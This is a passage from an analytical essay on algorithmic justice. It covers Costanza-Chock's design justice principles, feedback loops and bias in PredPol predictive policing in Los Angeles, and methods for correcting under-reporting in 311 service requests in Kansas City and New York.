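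She also warns against assuming that an unequal system should be made equal. A face-recognition program that works well on Black women is more useful to the police who watch them. She writes that the right response is sometimes to refuse to build the system.

### Ten principles from Detroit

Costanza-Chock did not coin the phrase "design justice". In the summer of 2015, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers met for a workshop at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit, an annual gathering of activists and media makers. Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore planned the workshop because they thought that "design for good" relied too heavily on good intentions. The participants drafted shared principles, and the network that grew out of the workshop revised them and released ten in 2018. Costanza-Chock sits on the network's steering committee. By the time she wrote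 her introduction, more than 300 people and organisations had adopted the principles.

Three of the principles concern the purpose of design. Signatories promise to use design to sustain communities and help free them from oppression, to look for solutions that exploit neither people nor the earth, and to put a design's effect on a community ahead of the designer's intentions. Under two others, which concern control, the people directly affected by the outcome should be at the centre of the process, and communities should lead and control the results.

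Another three principles change what counts as expertise. Designers should act as facilitators, share their knowledge and tools, and treat everyone as an expert "based on their own lived experience". Under the remaining two, change should come from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, and designers should look for what a community already does well before proposing anything new.

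Some of this is too general to test. For example, few designers would say that their work exploits the earth. The demand for control is much easier to check, because one can usually find out whether the people affected could have changed or stopped a project.

Costanza-Chock also applies design justice to routine methods such as the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps whichever does better. Suppose an American site starts in English. About 41 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home, and some of those who would prefer Spanish will leave. When the company later tests a Spanish menu, its remaining visitors mostly prefer English, so the Spanish menu loses. Starting in English has created a feedback loop, even though the company ran every test honestly. A city that tests its complaints app on the residents who already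 use it could make the same mistake.

### Treating everyone the same

Many computer scientists have tried to make algorithms fair by having them treat similar people alike. Costanza-Chock compares this to the "colour-blind" view of the law that Collins criticised, in which equality means treating individuals identically regardless of how earlier discrimination has affected them.

Her main example is a model that recommends which students a university should admit. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender, much as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, and the university can retrain the model if the men get more offers. This catches direct discrimination, and Costanza-Chock would extend it to combinations of traits. But the test holds the rest of each applicant's record fixed, so it cannot detect how unequal schooling affected that record. The hospital risk score that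 Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a similar test, because changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

She calls her alternative algorithmic justice. The people designing the admissions model would first have to decide what result would be just. They might want a class that matches the population, or one with extra Latino students to make up for low numbers in earlier years. In her most extreme example, a university admits a whole class of women of colour to make up for its first hundred years. She doesn't say that every system should aim for such results, but she complains that designers rarely discuss what result would be just.

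Her complaint is fair, but her examples also show why they avoid choosing a target, since the possible targets conflict and she gives no rule for choosing among them. She acknowledges that her approach would often break American discrimination law. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions made it even harder to use. Her argument is more persuasive as a criticism of what paired tests leave out than as a procedure a public body could adopt.

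For some systems, Costanza-Chock rejects the choice between fairness and justice. Her book also includes Benjamin's example of the Florida court risk score. She would want to know how often the score wrongly flagged Black women and white women, as well as Black and white people overall. But she would rather jail as few people as possible before trial, and ultimately none, than spend money on a less biased score for deciding whom to jail.

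### Who keeps the results

Costanza-Chock wants the people most affected to decide what a just result would be. Institutions often agree that users should have some part in design, but she doubts that many of their methods achieve this.

Design teams commonly replace real users with "personas", invented users with a name, a picture and a short biography. Personas can help if they come from careful research, but Costanza-Chock writes that teams often make them up from their own assumptions. One website generates them at random. Disability simulation has a similar weakness. A designer who spends an hour in a wheelchair lacks a regular user's skills, so she underestimates what that user can do and may try to change disabled people's bodies when they would prefer a ramp.

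Inviting real people into the design process does not guarantee that they will control it or benefit from it. Costanza-Chock argues that participatory design in the United States has often lost the Scandinavian unions' concern with control, and has sometimes become a way to collect product ideas. Residents or customers attend an enjoyable workshop and describe their needs, and the company or university turns what they said into products, patents and careers. She calls this extractive because the participants supply the raw material and others keep most of the value.

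Costanza-Chock suggests drawing a project as a line that rises and falls with the community's power over it. The horizontal axis marks the stages of design, and the vertical axis uses the rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Designers might consult residents when gathering ideas and again when testing a prototype, yet give them no part in defining the problem or owning the result. They could truthfully say they had involved the community, but the drawing would show the stages where residents had no power.

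Costanza-Chock's standard for design justice has three parts. Inclusion means that people with direct experience of a problem take part throughout. Accountability means that those most affected lead the process and can hold the designers to their promises. Ownership means that they have a material share in the results, including any profit and credit. She recommends written agreements on roles, decisions and ownership, and community boards that can govern a project. The best precedent comes from disabled activists, who campaigned under the slogan "nothing about us without us". They used protests, lawsuits and lobbying to get access requirements into law and technical standards, so that a change of management could not simply remove them.

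The scanner's history partly supports this emphasis on control. TSA improved its software without giving trans travellers any power, so not every improvement requires participation in her strong sense. But the agency had also given them a say in who searched them, and could withdraw it within weeks of a change of government.

Costanza-Chock also draws on *#MoreThanCode*, a study on which she was lead author. The researchers interviewed 109 people who work on technology for social causes and held 11 focus groups. One funder described a tool that helped poor workers claim a tax credit. Many people used the English version, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions, and the funder did not know why. Another interviewee recalled a voting tool that used ordinary text messages, which could have let phone companies see how people voted. These stories show what designers can overlook,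 but the study did not compare community-led projects with others, so it can't establish whether they fail less often.

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in or close to algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They found that auditors often considered it important to involve people whom algorithms might harm, but rarely did so. They recommended involving these people directly and setting up a standard way to report harm. The respondents were describing their own work, so their answers would, if anything, tend to understate this gap.

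### Who speaks for the community

Costanza-Chock's standard depends on knowing who the community is. At the airport, the community might be trans travellers, everyone the scanner wrongly flags, or all passengers, who also have an interest in the scanner finding weapons. She uses a project on rising rents to discuss this problem. Many planners would bring tenants, landlords, developers and officials together. A design justice project might interview them all, but organisations representing the tenants facing displacement would then lead the work.

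Working through community organisations prevents the most powerful people in the room from dominating, but it can be difficult to choose the right organisation. A tenants' group may have few members, or may speak mainly for people with time to attend meetings. Costanza-Chock looks for groups whose leaders come from the affected population and answer to it, which is sensible where such groups exist. They may not exist for people under investigation for welfare fraud, many of whom would not want their neighbours to know that they belonged to one.

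Lived experience is also better evidence about some questions than others. Costanza-Chock knew that scanners repeatedly stopped her and what the search felt like. But going through a checkpoint can't show anyone how many weapons the scanner would miss if TSA made it less sensitive. Similarly, Buolamwini began her research after face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask, but she needed 1,270 photographs to answer the question that experience raised.

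Designers still have a good practical reason to take users' experience seriously. The management scholar Eric von Hippel found that users often modify products themselves because explaining an unusual need to the manufacturer takes too much effort. Costanza-Chock adds that the effort is greater when designers live very differently from the user. A designer who has never set off a scanner may not think to ask why it happens. The principle that everyone is an expert is convincing if it means that people know things about their own lives that designers don't, but much less convincing if it means that this knowledge can replace measurement.

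Disagreement within a community is the hardest problem. When cities cut ramps into kerbs for wheelchair users, blind pedestrians lost the edge they had used to find the end of the pavement. Cities added strips of raised bumps, which some wheelchair users find uncomfortable to cross. Both groups are disabled and have direct experience, so putting disabled people in charge does not settle what the kerb should look like. The dispute over airport searches is more bitter. A woman who wants only officers born female to search her can also claim to speak from experience, and the order behind TSA's 2025 rule has "Defending Women" in its title.

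Costanza-Chock would give priority to people whom the matrix of domination puts at the greatest disadvantage. That helps when a landlord disagrees with a tenant, but less when each side has a disadvantage that the other lacks, and Collins herself wrote that no group has a clear view of the whole. In her discussion of product tests, Costanza-Chock acknowledges that if men and women prefer different versions, someone must decide whose preference to favour, but she leaves the decision to the designers. A community that leads a project needs a way to settle its own disputes, such as a vote or an elected board, and the ten principles do not provide one.

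Benjamin, who commented on early drafts of the book, has a more basic doubt about whether justice gains anything from being called design. Costanza-Chock cites this scepticism but keeps the word, because she thinks everyone designs but only some people are paid and credited for it. She therefore wants to share out the pay, credit and control. Both agree that some systems should not exist, but principles written for designers are easier to apply once a project is under way and give less help in deciding whether to have one. Costanza-Chock's account of the scanner also mentions the security expert Bruce Schneier, who calls much airport screening "security theater". If he is right, even a scanner that treated every passenger equally would search them for little benefit.

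## Predictive policing in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began testing PredPol in 2011 and dropped it in April 2020. The software's maps marked the boxes where burglaries and car thefts were most likely during the next shift, but it did not rate individuals. Critics feared that the software would keep sending officers back to the same Black and Latino districts. The company replied that the software was sending officers to the people most at risk of becoming victims.

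### An aftershock model for burglary

The project began when Bill Bratton, then the city's police chief, sent a lieutenant to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to look for research the police could use. According to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by the technology news organisation The Markup and its partner Gizmodo, the lieutenant came across Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who thought of criminals as foragers choosing what to hunt. Brantingham later founded PredPol with George Mohler, a specialist in mathematical models of crime.

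They borrowed their method from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for the houses around it. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, calculated the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would raise the box's expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first, and by about half that a week later.

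In the Los Angeles trials, the software repeated this calculation every morning for every box and marked the top 20 in each police division. Officers received a printed map at roll call and were told to "get in the box" when they were free. The formula includes no information about the people who live in a box. In the Southwest Division, 62% of the marked boxes were still on the map 30 days later, so some residents could expect extra patrols for weeks.

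### How two equal districts come to look different

A small example shows how a feedback loop could arise. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 55 incidents in the first and 45 in the second, perhaps because they used to patrol the first more. Officers on patrol then record 10 more crimes a month, all of which they come across themselves.

If every patrol goes to the district with more records, the first district gains 120 records in a year and the second gains none. The counts are then 175 and 45, and the first district appears to have 80% of the crime. If the police split their patrols in proportion to the records, the first district gains 5.5 records a month and the second gains 4.5. After a year the counts are 121 and 99. The first district still has 55% of the records, so the original error remains, and more than twice as much data now appears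 to support it.

Real patrols also involve chance. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this chance with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Red balls stand for the first district's records and black balls for the second's. Each day someone draws a ball, and an officer patrols the district of that colour. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime.

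When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting numbers. Starting from 55 red and 45 black balls, that level would average 55% and fall between 45% and 65% in about 95% of cases. The police would not learn that the districts had equal crime, however long the patrols continued.

The result is worse when the districts differ even slightly. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the urn model eventually sends practically every patrol to the second. Each visit there adds slightly more balls on average, which leads to more visits, and nothing in the model corrects the imbalance.

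Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes officers discover. If 55% of patrols go to the first district, the police discard 55% of the records from there and 45% of those from the second. In the example, the first district would produce 5.5 new records a month and keep 45% of them, while the second would produce 4.5 and keep 55%, so each would add about 2.5. The first district's share would fall to 53% after a year and continue towards 50%. When the researchers simulated PredPol with data from Oakland, California, its forecasts varied widely from run to run, but with the correction they stayed close to the right split. The method assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, so it may fail if they search harder in one district than in another.

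Residents' calls to the police do not depend on patrols in the same way. If calls supplied all 10 records a month, and residents of both districts were equally likely to call, each district would add five records wherever officers patrolled. The first district's share would fall to 52% in a year without any correction. Ensign and colleagues found that a mixture of calls and officers' discoveries weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. The strength of the loop therefore depends partly on who creates the records, and the two best-known studies of PredPol's algorithm used very different records.

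### Drug crime in Oakland and burglary in Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied drug crime because a health survey contained information about it that police records lacked. They combined the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real demographics, to estimate how many people in each area used drugs. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city.

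Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times that rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second run, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

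PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. Some critics had pointed out that the study placed drug users at their homes, though people also take drugs elsewhere. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing. She added that the data included reports that had not led to an arrest. She argued more broadly that any records that miss more crime in some places than in others will bias an algorithm's predictions.

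Mohler and colleagues ran the field trials in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, using reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes for the map, and a random draw decided which version officers received. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. The trials covered 510 days in total, counting each division's days separately.

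The algorithm predicted where crimes would occur more accurately than the analyst did. In the Southwest Division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers used the analyst's map, while the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers used the algorithm's map. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1%. The researchers also estimated that patrols using the algorithm's map cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in an average division.

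That second result is much less certain. Mohler and colleagues looked at whether crime was lower on days when officers spent longer in the boxes, rather than comparing crime on the two kinds of day. The draw decided which map officers used but not how long they stayed. Officers have more free time when fewer people call for help, so quiet days may partly explain the longer patrols. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Five of the seven authors, including Mohler and Brantingham, also held stock in PredPol.

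In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledged that the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm cut crime more than the analysts did. They mainly studied whom the police arrested, and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analysts' map. On the algorithm's days, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes. The researchers attributed this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

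These results are compatible with Lum and Isaac's. Officers create most drug records by searching people, so a forecast based on those records tends to send them back to where they searched before. A burglary usually enters the records because the victim calls, which does not depend on where officers were patrolling. Lum and Isaac also compared the forecasts with an estimate of actual drug use, whereas Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with human analysts. If the analysts were already sending officers to the wrong places, that comparison would not have revealed the bias of an equally biased algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues' study also left out stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

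PredPol's defence depends on its customers following its advice about which crimes to forecast. The Markup found that four of them had used the software to forecast drug crimes anyway. One was Piscataway, New Jersey, where the police chief could not recall being advised against it.

### The leaked forecasts

The Markup could check this because PredPol had left its forecasts on an unprotected server, which reporters found through a link on the LAPD's website. They analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 police forces from 2018 to 2021. In 32 of the 38 areas, the most targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the area as a whole, according to The Markup's (2021) account of its method. In Los Angeles, these neighbourhoods were poorer and more heavily Latino than the rest of the city. In one mostly white part of Northridge, every forecast fell on a block where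 almost all the residents were Latino.

This analysis compares the forecasts with data on residents, but not with data on crimes. A perfect forecast could produce the same pattern if poorer districts had more burglaries. MacDonald told The Markup that the forecasts were unbiased because victims themselves report the crimes. But federal surveys suggest that victims reported less than a third of property crimes in 2020. That average includes minor thefts, and people may be more likely to report a burglary or a stolen car. Households earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Police reports can therefore overstate crime in poor districts relative to rich ones, whereas under-reporting of service requests in New York tends to hide poor districts' problems.

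A difference of 12% can matter because PredPol marked only the highest-ranked boxes. A slightly higher count could put one box on the map every day and keep a similar one off it, as in the example where every patrol goes to the district with 55 records. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for a low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area a few miles away. Differences in reporting are unlikely to explain all of that gap, but the ranking could have exaggerated their effect.

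It is also unclear how much the forecasts changed what officers did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, The Markup found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. In February 2019, an LAPD officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man, for smoking in a no-smoking area near MacArthur Park, where PredPol had forecast a crime for that shift. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and Moses spent the night in jail. The LAPD did not answer when reporters asked whether the forecast had brought the officer there.

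The Markup later tested the software's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, and reported in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts had come true. Plainfield suited the test because its police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so officers were unlikely to have deterred the predicted crimes. The reporters counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in the right place during the right shift.

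The success rate of under 0.5% makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the types PredPol forecast, so even if each crime had matched a separate prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives the more useful figure, which is that 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, happened where and when the software had forecast them. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

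Officers may learn little new from a forecast, even if it is more accurate than chance. Ana Lalley, Elgin's police chief, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. A police captain in Plainfield, where the first year's subscription cost $20,500, said the money might have done more good in the department's youth mentoring programme.

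### Protection and burden

Benjamin holds that a forecast can match the crime rate and still be unjust, so better data would not satisfy her. She would compare the forecast with each group's share of the population. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team also found a way to even out the patrols, but it made the forecasts less accurate.

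The company did not adopt the change. MacDonald told The Markup that it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". He had a financial interest in saying so, but his argument is worth answering. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, but one has 60 burglaries a year and the other has 20. If the police divide their patrols equally, the first district gets a third as much patrol per burglary as the second. Its residents, who in many American cities would be mostly Black or Latino, could reasonably complain that the city was neglecting them.

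If the police instead assign patrols according to the number of burglaries, the first district gets three times as many patrols as the second. Nearly all the people who encounter those officers have committed no burglary, and some will be jailed over something like Moses's unpaid fine. The Markup cites research which found that Black and Latino boys stopped by police later suffered more distress and committed more offences. The same households therefore need protection from burglars and suffer most of the harm from the patrols.

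MacDonald's reply works only if the patrols prevent enough crime to justify that burden. The best evidence for this is the Los Angeles trial, which found a small and quite uncertain effect. The police also cannot easily find out how much crime each district has. Victim surveys avoid the bias in police records, but, as Lum and Isaac point out, they give national estimates that reveal little about any one neighbourhood.

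A city can also use a crime map without sending more police. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers found that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the data to choose where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. Residents of high-crime districts have a claim to protection, but patrols may not be the best way to provide it. However, these projects would not protect someone whose house is likely to be burgled tonight.

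### The campaign to end it

The Markup contacted local activists in at least six cities who had never heard that their police used PredPol. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, a pastor who had chaired the city's task force on diversity said PredPol had never come up.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles activist group, had been investigating the police department's use of data for years when it published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* in May 2018. The report covers PredPol and LASER, a separate police programme that picked out individuals as well as places. According to The Intercept (2018), the coalition drew on residents' testimony, a survey and newly released police documents, and described the result of the programmes as a "racist feedback loop".

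According to the summary in Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the coalition's report regards policing as "inherently violent and flawed by design" and seeks to abolish it, not to increase transparency or oversight. The coalition did not ask for a fairer algorithm either. On that view, the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose would not help, because it would produce a more accurate map for patrols that the coalition does not want.

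The group took its case to the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD. Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* describes a 2018 meeting where the coalition's Jamie Garcia said that data "will always be used to criminalize Black, brown and poor people". The coalition also asked the commission's inspector general to investigate, and his office published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reported that the department had no reliable way to tell whether the software worked.

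The LAPD ended LASER's hot-spot zones the next month but kept PredPol. At a commission meeting in 2019, residents said the programmes had exposed them to more frequent and more violent confrontations with the police, Courthouse News reported. Graduate students from UCLA read out a letter asking the commissioners to reject Brantingham's research.

The residents' testimony is good evidence of how they experienced the patrols, which neither the trial nor the leaked forecasts recorded. It is weaker evidence about PredPol itself, because someone stopped by an officer cannot see whether a box on a map brought the officer there, and the LAPD would not say even when reporters asked about a particular case. This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to repair the software, but less to the coalition, which objected to the patrols whatever had prompted them. The coalition did not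 speak for everyone in these districts, and a resident who had just been burgled might have wanted more officers on the street.

In April 2020 the department stopped using PredPol. Police chief Michel Moore gave the cost as the reason, as the pandemic was straining the city's budget, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that organising, not the pandemic, had ended the programme. Both probably contributed. The budget explains the timing, but the coalition had asked for the investigation in which the department's own inspector general could not tell whether PredPol worked. That finding would have made an expense of hundreds of thousands of dollars harder to defend.

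### Forecasting after PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells police a gunshot detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's patrol software. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. But it had owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, since 2018. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, expected in 2021 that large companies would keep making such forecasts within broader police software but stop calling them predictive policing.

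Replacing PredPol with another forecasting model does not necessarily make patrols fairer. The 2026 study *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared PredPol with two other models in a simulation of Baltimore. PredPol was generally the fairest of the three, both between racial groups and between neighbourhoods. In most scenarios, though, its fairness gap between neighbourhoods grew the fastest, as one would expect from a feedback loop.

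The United States has no federal ban on place-based forecasting, so the decision falls mostly to cities and states. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's early customers, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's guidelines treat maps of likely burglaries as generally outside the ban, since they assess places rather than people. The ban could still apply if police used a district's forecast to score the people who live there.

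## Service requests from residents in New York City

New York City often learns of a fallen tree or a broken pavement only when somebody reports it to the 311 service, so a district whose residents report less looks as if it needs less. Los Angeles had the opposite problem, because police patrols could add to the crime records of the districts they visited.

New Yorkers contact 311 about non-emergency problems, from potholes to flats without heating. They can phone at any hour in 175 languages, or use a website, an app or text messages. According to the City of New York's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report*, 311 took 17.4 million calls in the year to June 2025, and the city completed 3.8 million service requests.

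*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, by Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg, describes how the parks department handles requests about street trees. The department first decides whether to send an inspector, giving priority to more dangerous kinds of problem, problems that several people have reported and older reports. The inspector rates the risk, and a maintenance crew may follow. Between mid-2017 and mid-2020, inspectors followed up 63% of requests. Even if staff treat every report alike, a tree that residents report late enters this process late, and one that nobody reports never enters it.

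A low number of reports is therefore ambiguous, because a district may have few problems or its residents may report few of them. Boston's Street Bump app did not rely on complaints, but its data were similarly ambiguous for districts where few people had smartphones. One way to find out how many problems a district has is to inspect its streets.

### Complaints and street conditions in Kansas City

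Kansas City, Missouri, had already looked. Its public works department had inspected nearly 30,000 stretches of street and scored each from 0 to 100, where 100 means newly paved. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared these scores with about 48,000 complaints that residents had made to the city's own 311 service about street conditions between 2014 and 2017. They divided the city into squares 500 metres on a side and calculated how many complaints each should produce:

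expected complaints = u × (100 − S)/100 × L × H

Here S is the square's average street score, L is its miles of street, H is its number of plots of land, and u is the city's average number of complaints per mile per plot. Suppose two squares have the same miles of street and number of plots, but the streets score 40 in one and 70 in the other. The formula gives the first square twice as many expected complaints, say 20 compared with 10. If the city receives 10 complaints from each, the first square has a reporting rate of 0.5 and the second has a rate of 1. Kontokosta and Hong classed any square with a rate below 1 as under-reporting.

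They found 407 under-reporting squares and 583 over-reporting ones. Residents of the under-reporting squares were 55% Black and 34% white, with a median income of about $36,000. Residents of the over-reporting squares were 80% white, with a median income of about $77,000. The under-reporting squares had worse streets, with an average score below 50 compared with 68. Satisfaction doesn't explain the under-reporting, since residents of those squares rated street maintenance 2.15 out of 5 in a city survey, while residents elsewhere rated it 2.91.

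Residents of the under-reporting squares did use 311, but most of their complaints concerned public safety, particularly the condition of buildings. Over half of the complaints from the over-reporting squares were about pavements, rubbish, trees and similar nuisances. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that people with dangerous buildings nearby save their complaints for the most serious problems.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The formula multiplies street length by the number of plots, so doubling both quadruples the expected number of complaints. This makes closely built districts more likely to count as under-reporting. Kontokosta and Hong report a tenfold difference in pothole complaints per mile per plot, but the raw averages were similar, at 2.5 complaints per square in the areas with worse streets and 3.1 in the others.

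Kontokosta and Hong then used the reporting rates to reweight pothole complaints. A complaint from a square with a rate of 0.5 would count double, and one from a square with a rate of 2 would count half. If the city allocated repairs by complaints alone, the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 repairs and the richest quarter 401. With the reweighted complaints, the poorest quarter would get 626 and the richest 320.

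The weights depend on the street scores, however, and inspecting every street takes time and money. A city with recent scores could use them to allocate repairs, which would give the poorest quarter 543 repairs and the richest 319. Complaints are still useful for finding potholes that have appeared since the last inspection.

### What repeat reports reveal

New York has no up-to-date score for every street tree. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, one of whom works for the parks department, found a way to estimate under-reporting from the reports themselves. Ecologists have a similar problem, and they use repeat sightings of the species they have found to estimate how many a survey has missed.

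Suppose a tree falls and someone reports it. From then on the city knows that the tree is down, and it can count how many other people report the same tree before an inspector arrives. That count reflects how readily people in the area report problems, and does not depend on how many trees fall there. The calculation is:

reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

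average wait for a first report = 1 ÷ reporting rate

If six more people report the tree in three days, the rate is two reports a day, so a first report of a tree like this would take half a day on average. If one more person reports it in five days, the rate is 0.2 a day and the average wait is five days. The first report has to be left out of the count because the city only knows about trees with at least one report, so including it would make every district seem to report faster than it does.

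One tree provides very little information, so the researchers combined 81,638 incidents in a statistical model. The model estimated how the reporting rate varied with location, type of problem, risk, and the tree's size and condition.

The calculation works only if reports arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Repeat calls from the same person are not independent, so the researchers used anonymised caller records to remove them where they could. The rate must also be the same before and after the first report, but it would fall if people stopped calling because they assumed the city already knew.

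Most incidents had no repeat reports. To account for this, the researchers assumed that some problems would never get a second report, perhaps because an official had marked the tree as already reported. The model put about two-thirds of incidents in this group, so the estimated rates depend heavily on the remaining third.

The method also suits only problems that several strangers might come across. It does not work well for bed bugs in a flat, since the people who might report them probably talk to each other. For similar reasons, it would not help much with a broken boiler or an illegal basement flat.

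Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Because the researchers knew roughly when the damage had happened, they could compare the real delays with their estimates. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, the correlation between estimated and real delays was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. For single incidents it was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore much better for comparing groups of incidents than for dating a single incident.

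Residents of Queens took about twice as long as residents of Manhattan to report similar problems:

| Type of problem | Average wait in Manhattan | Average wait in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

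The differences between boroughs do not simply follow income. Brooklyn was the slowest of the five to report problems, and the Bronx, the poorest, was faster than Queens. Slow reporting does not necessarily mean that residents are reluctant to call, since less crowded districts have fewer passers-by to notice a fallen branch. But reporting rates were still linked to income, education and race after the researchers accounted for density. An increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population, a typical difference between districts, was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher.

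Slow reporting accounts for only part of the delay. The city dealt with the most dangerous tree problems in Manhattan within two days of when they occurred, but took up to 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly, but the city was slow to fix them. Hamel and Holliday (2024), in *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, found a similar pattern in 42 million 311 calls to American cities, with faster responses on average in rich, white neighbourhoods. They suggest that the difference may not be deliberate, because poorer and non-white neighbourhoods tend to ask for work that takes longer.

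### Correcting for slow reporting

The parks department could use the estimates to rank requests by when a problem probably began. Suppose residents report a hazardous tree in Manhattan on Monday and a similar one in Queens on Tuesday. Based on average reporting delays, the Queens tree probably became dangerous about a day earlier, so it would move ahead in the queue. But the department would often get the order wrong, because the results for single incidents are weak. It could more safely use the estimates to decide how many inspectors each area needs, or where to send them to look for unreported problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg wrote that the department was "actively considering" all of these changes.

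Liu and Garg used simulations to estimate how much the department could gain by dividing its inspections differently among boroughs and types of problem. They counted a request that was never inspected as a 100-day delay and gave more weight to urgent problems. One balanced policy, designed with data from 2019 and tested on requests from 2022, reduced the total delay, weighted by urgency, by about a third compared with the department's real inspections. It also halved the gap between the best and worst served boroughs. A policy can improve both measures because a long delay in one borough also slows the city's overall service.

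These results measure delay from the first report, so they do not correct for under-reporting. The fairest policy in the simulation would have cut Queens's share of inspections from 39.6% to 35.4% and raised Brooklyn's from 29.5% to 34.2%. More inspectors might well help Brooklyn, which is also slow to report. But a city that equalised only the wait after a report could leave a fallen tree in Queens lying longer than one in Manhattan. Liu and Garg note that the city could add the estimated reporting delays to their model to equalise the whole wait.

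It is unclear whether the parks department has adopted any of this. New York law requires agencies to disclose the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that materially affect the public. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 such tools for 2025, but the parks, housing and buildings departments reported none. Parks either had not used the estimates or did not think they counted as a tool.

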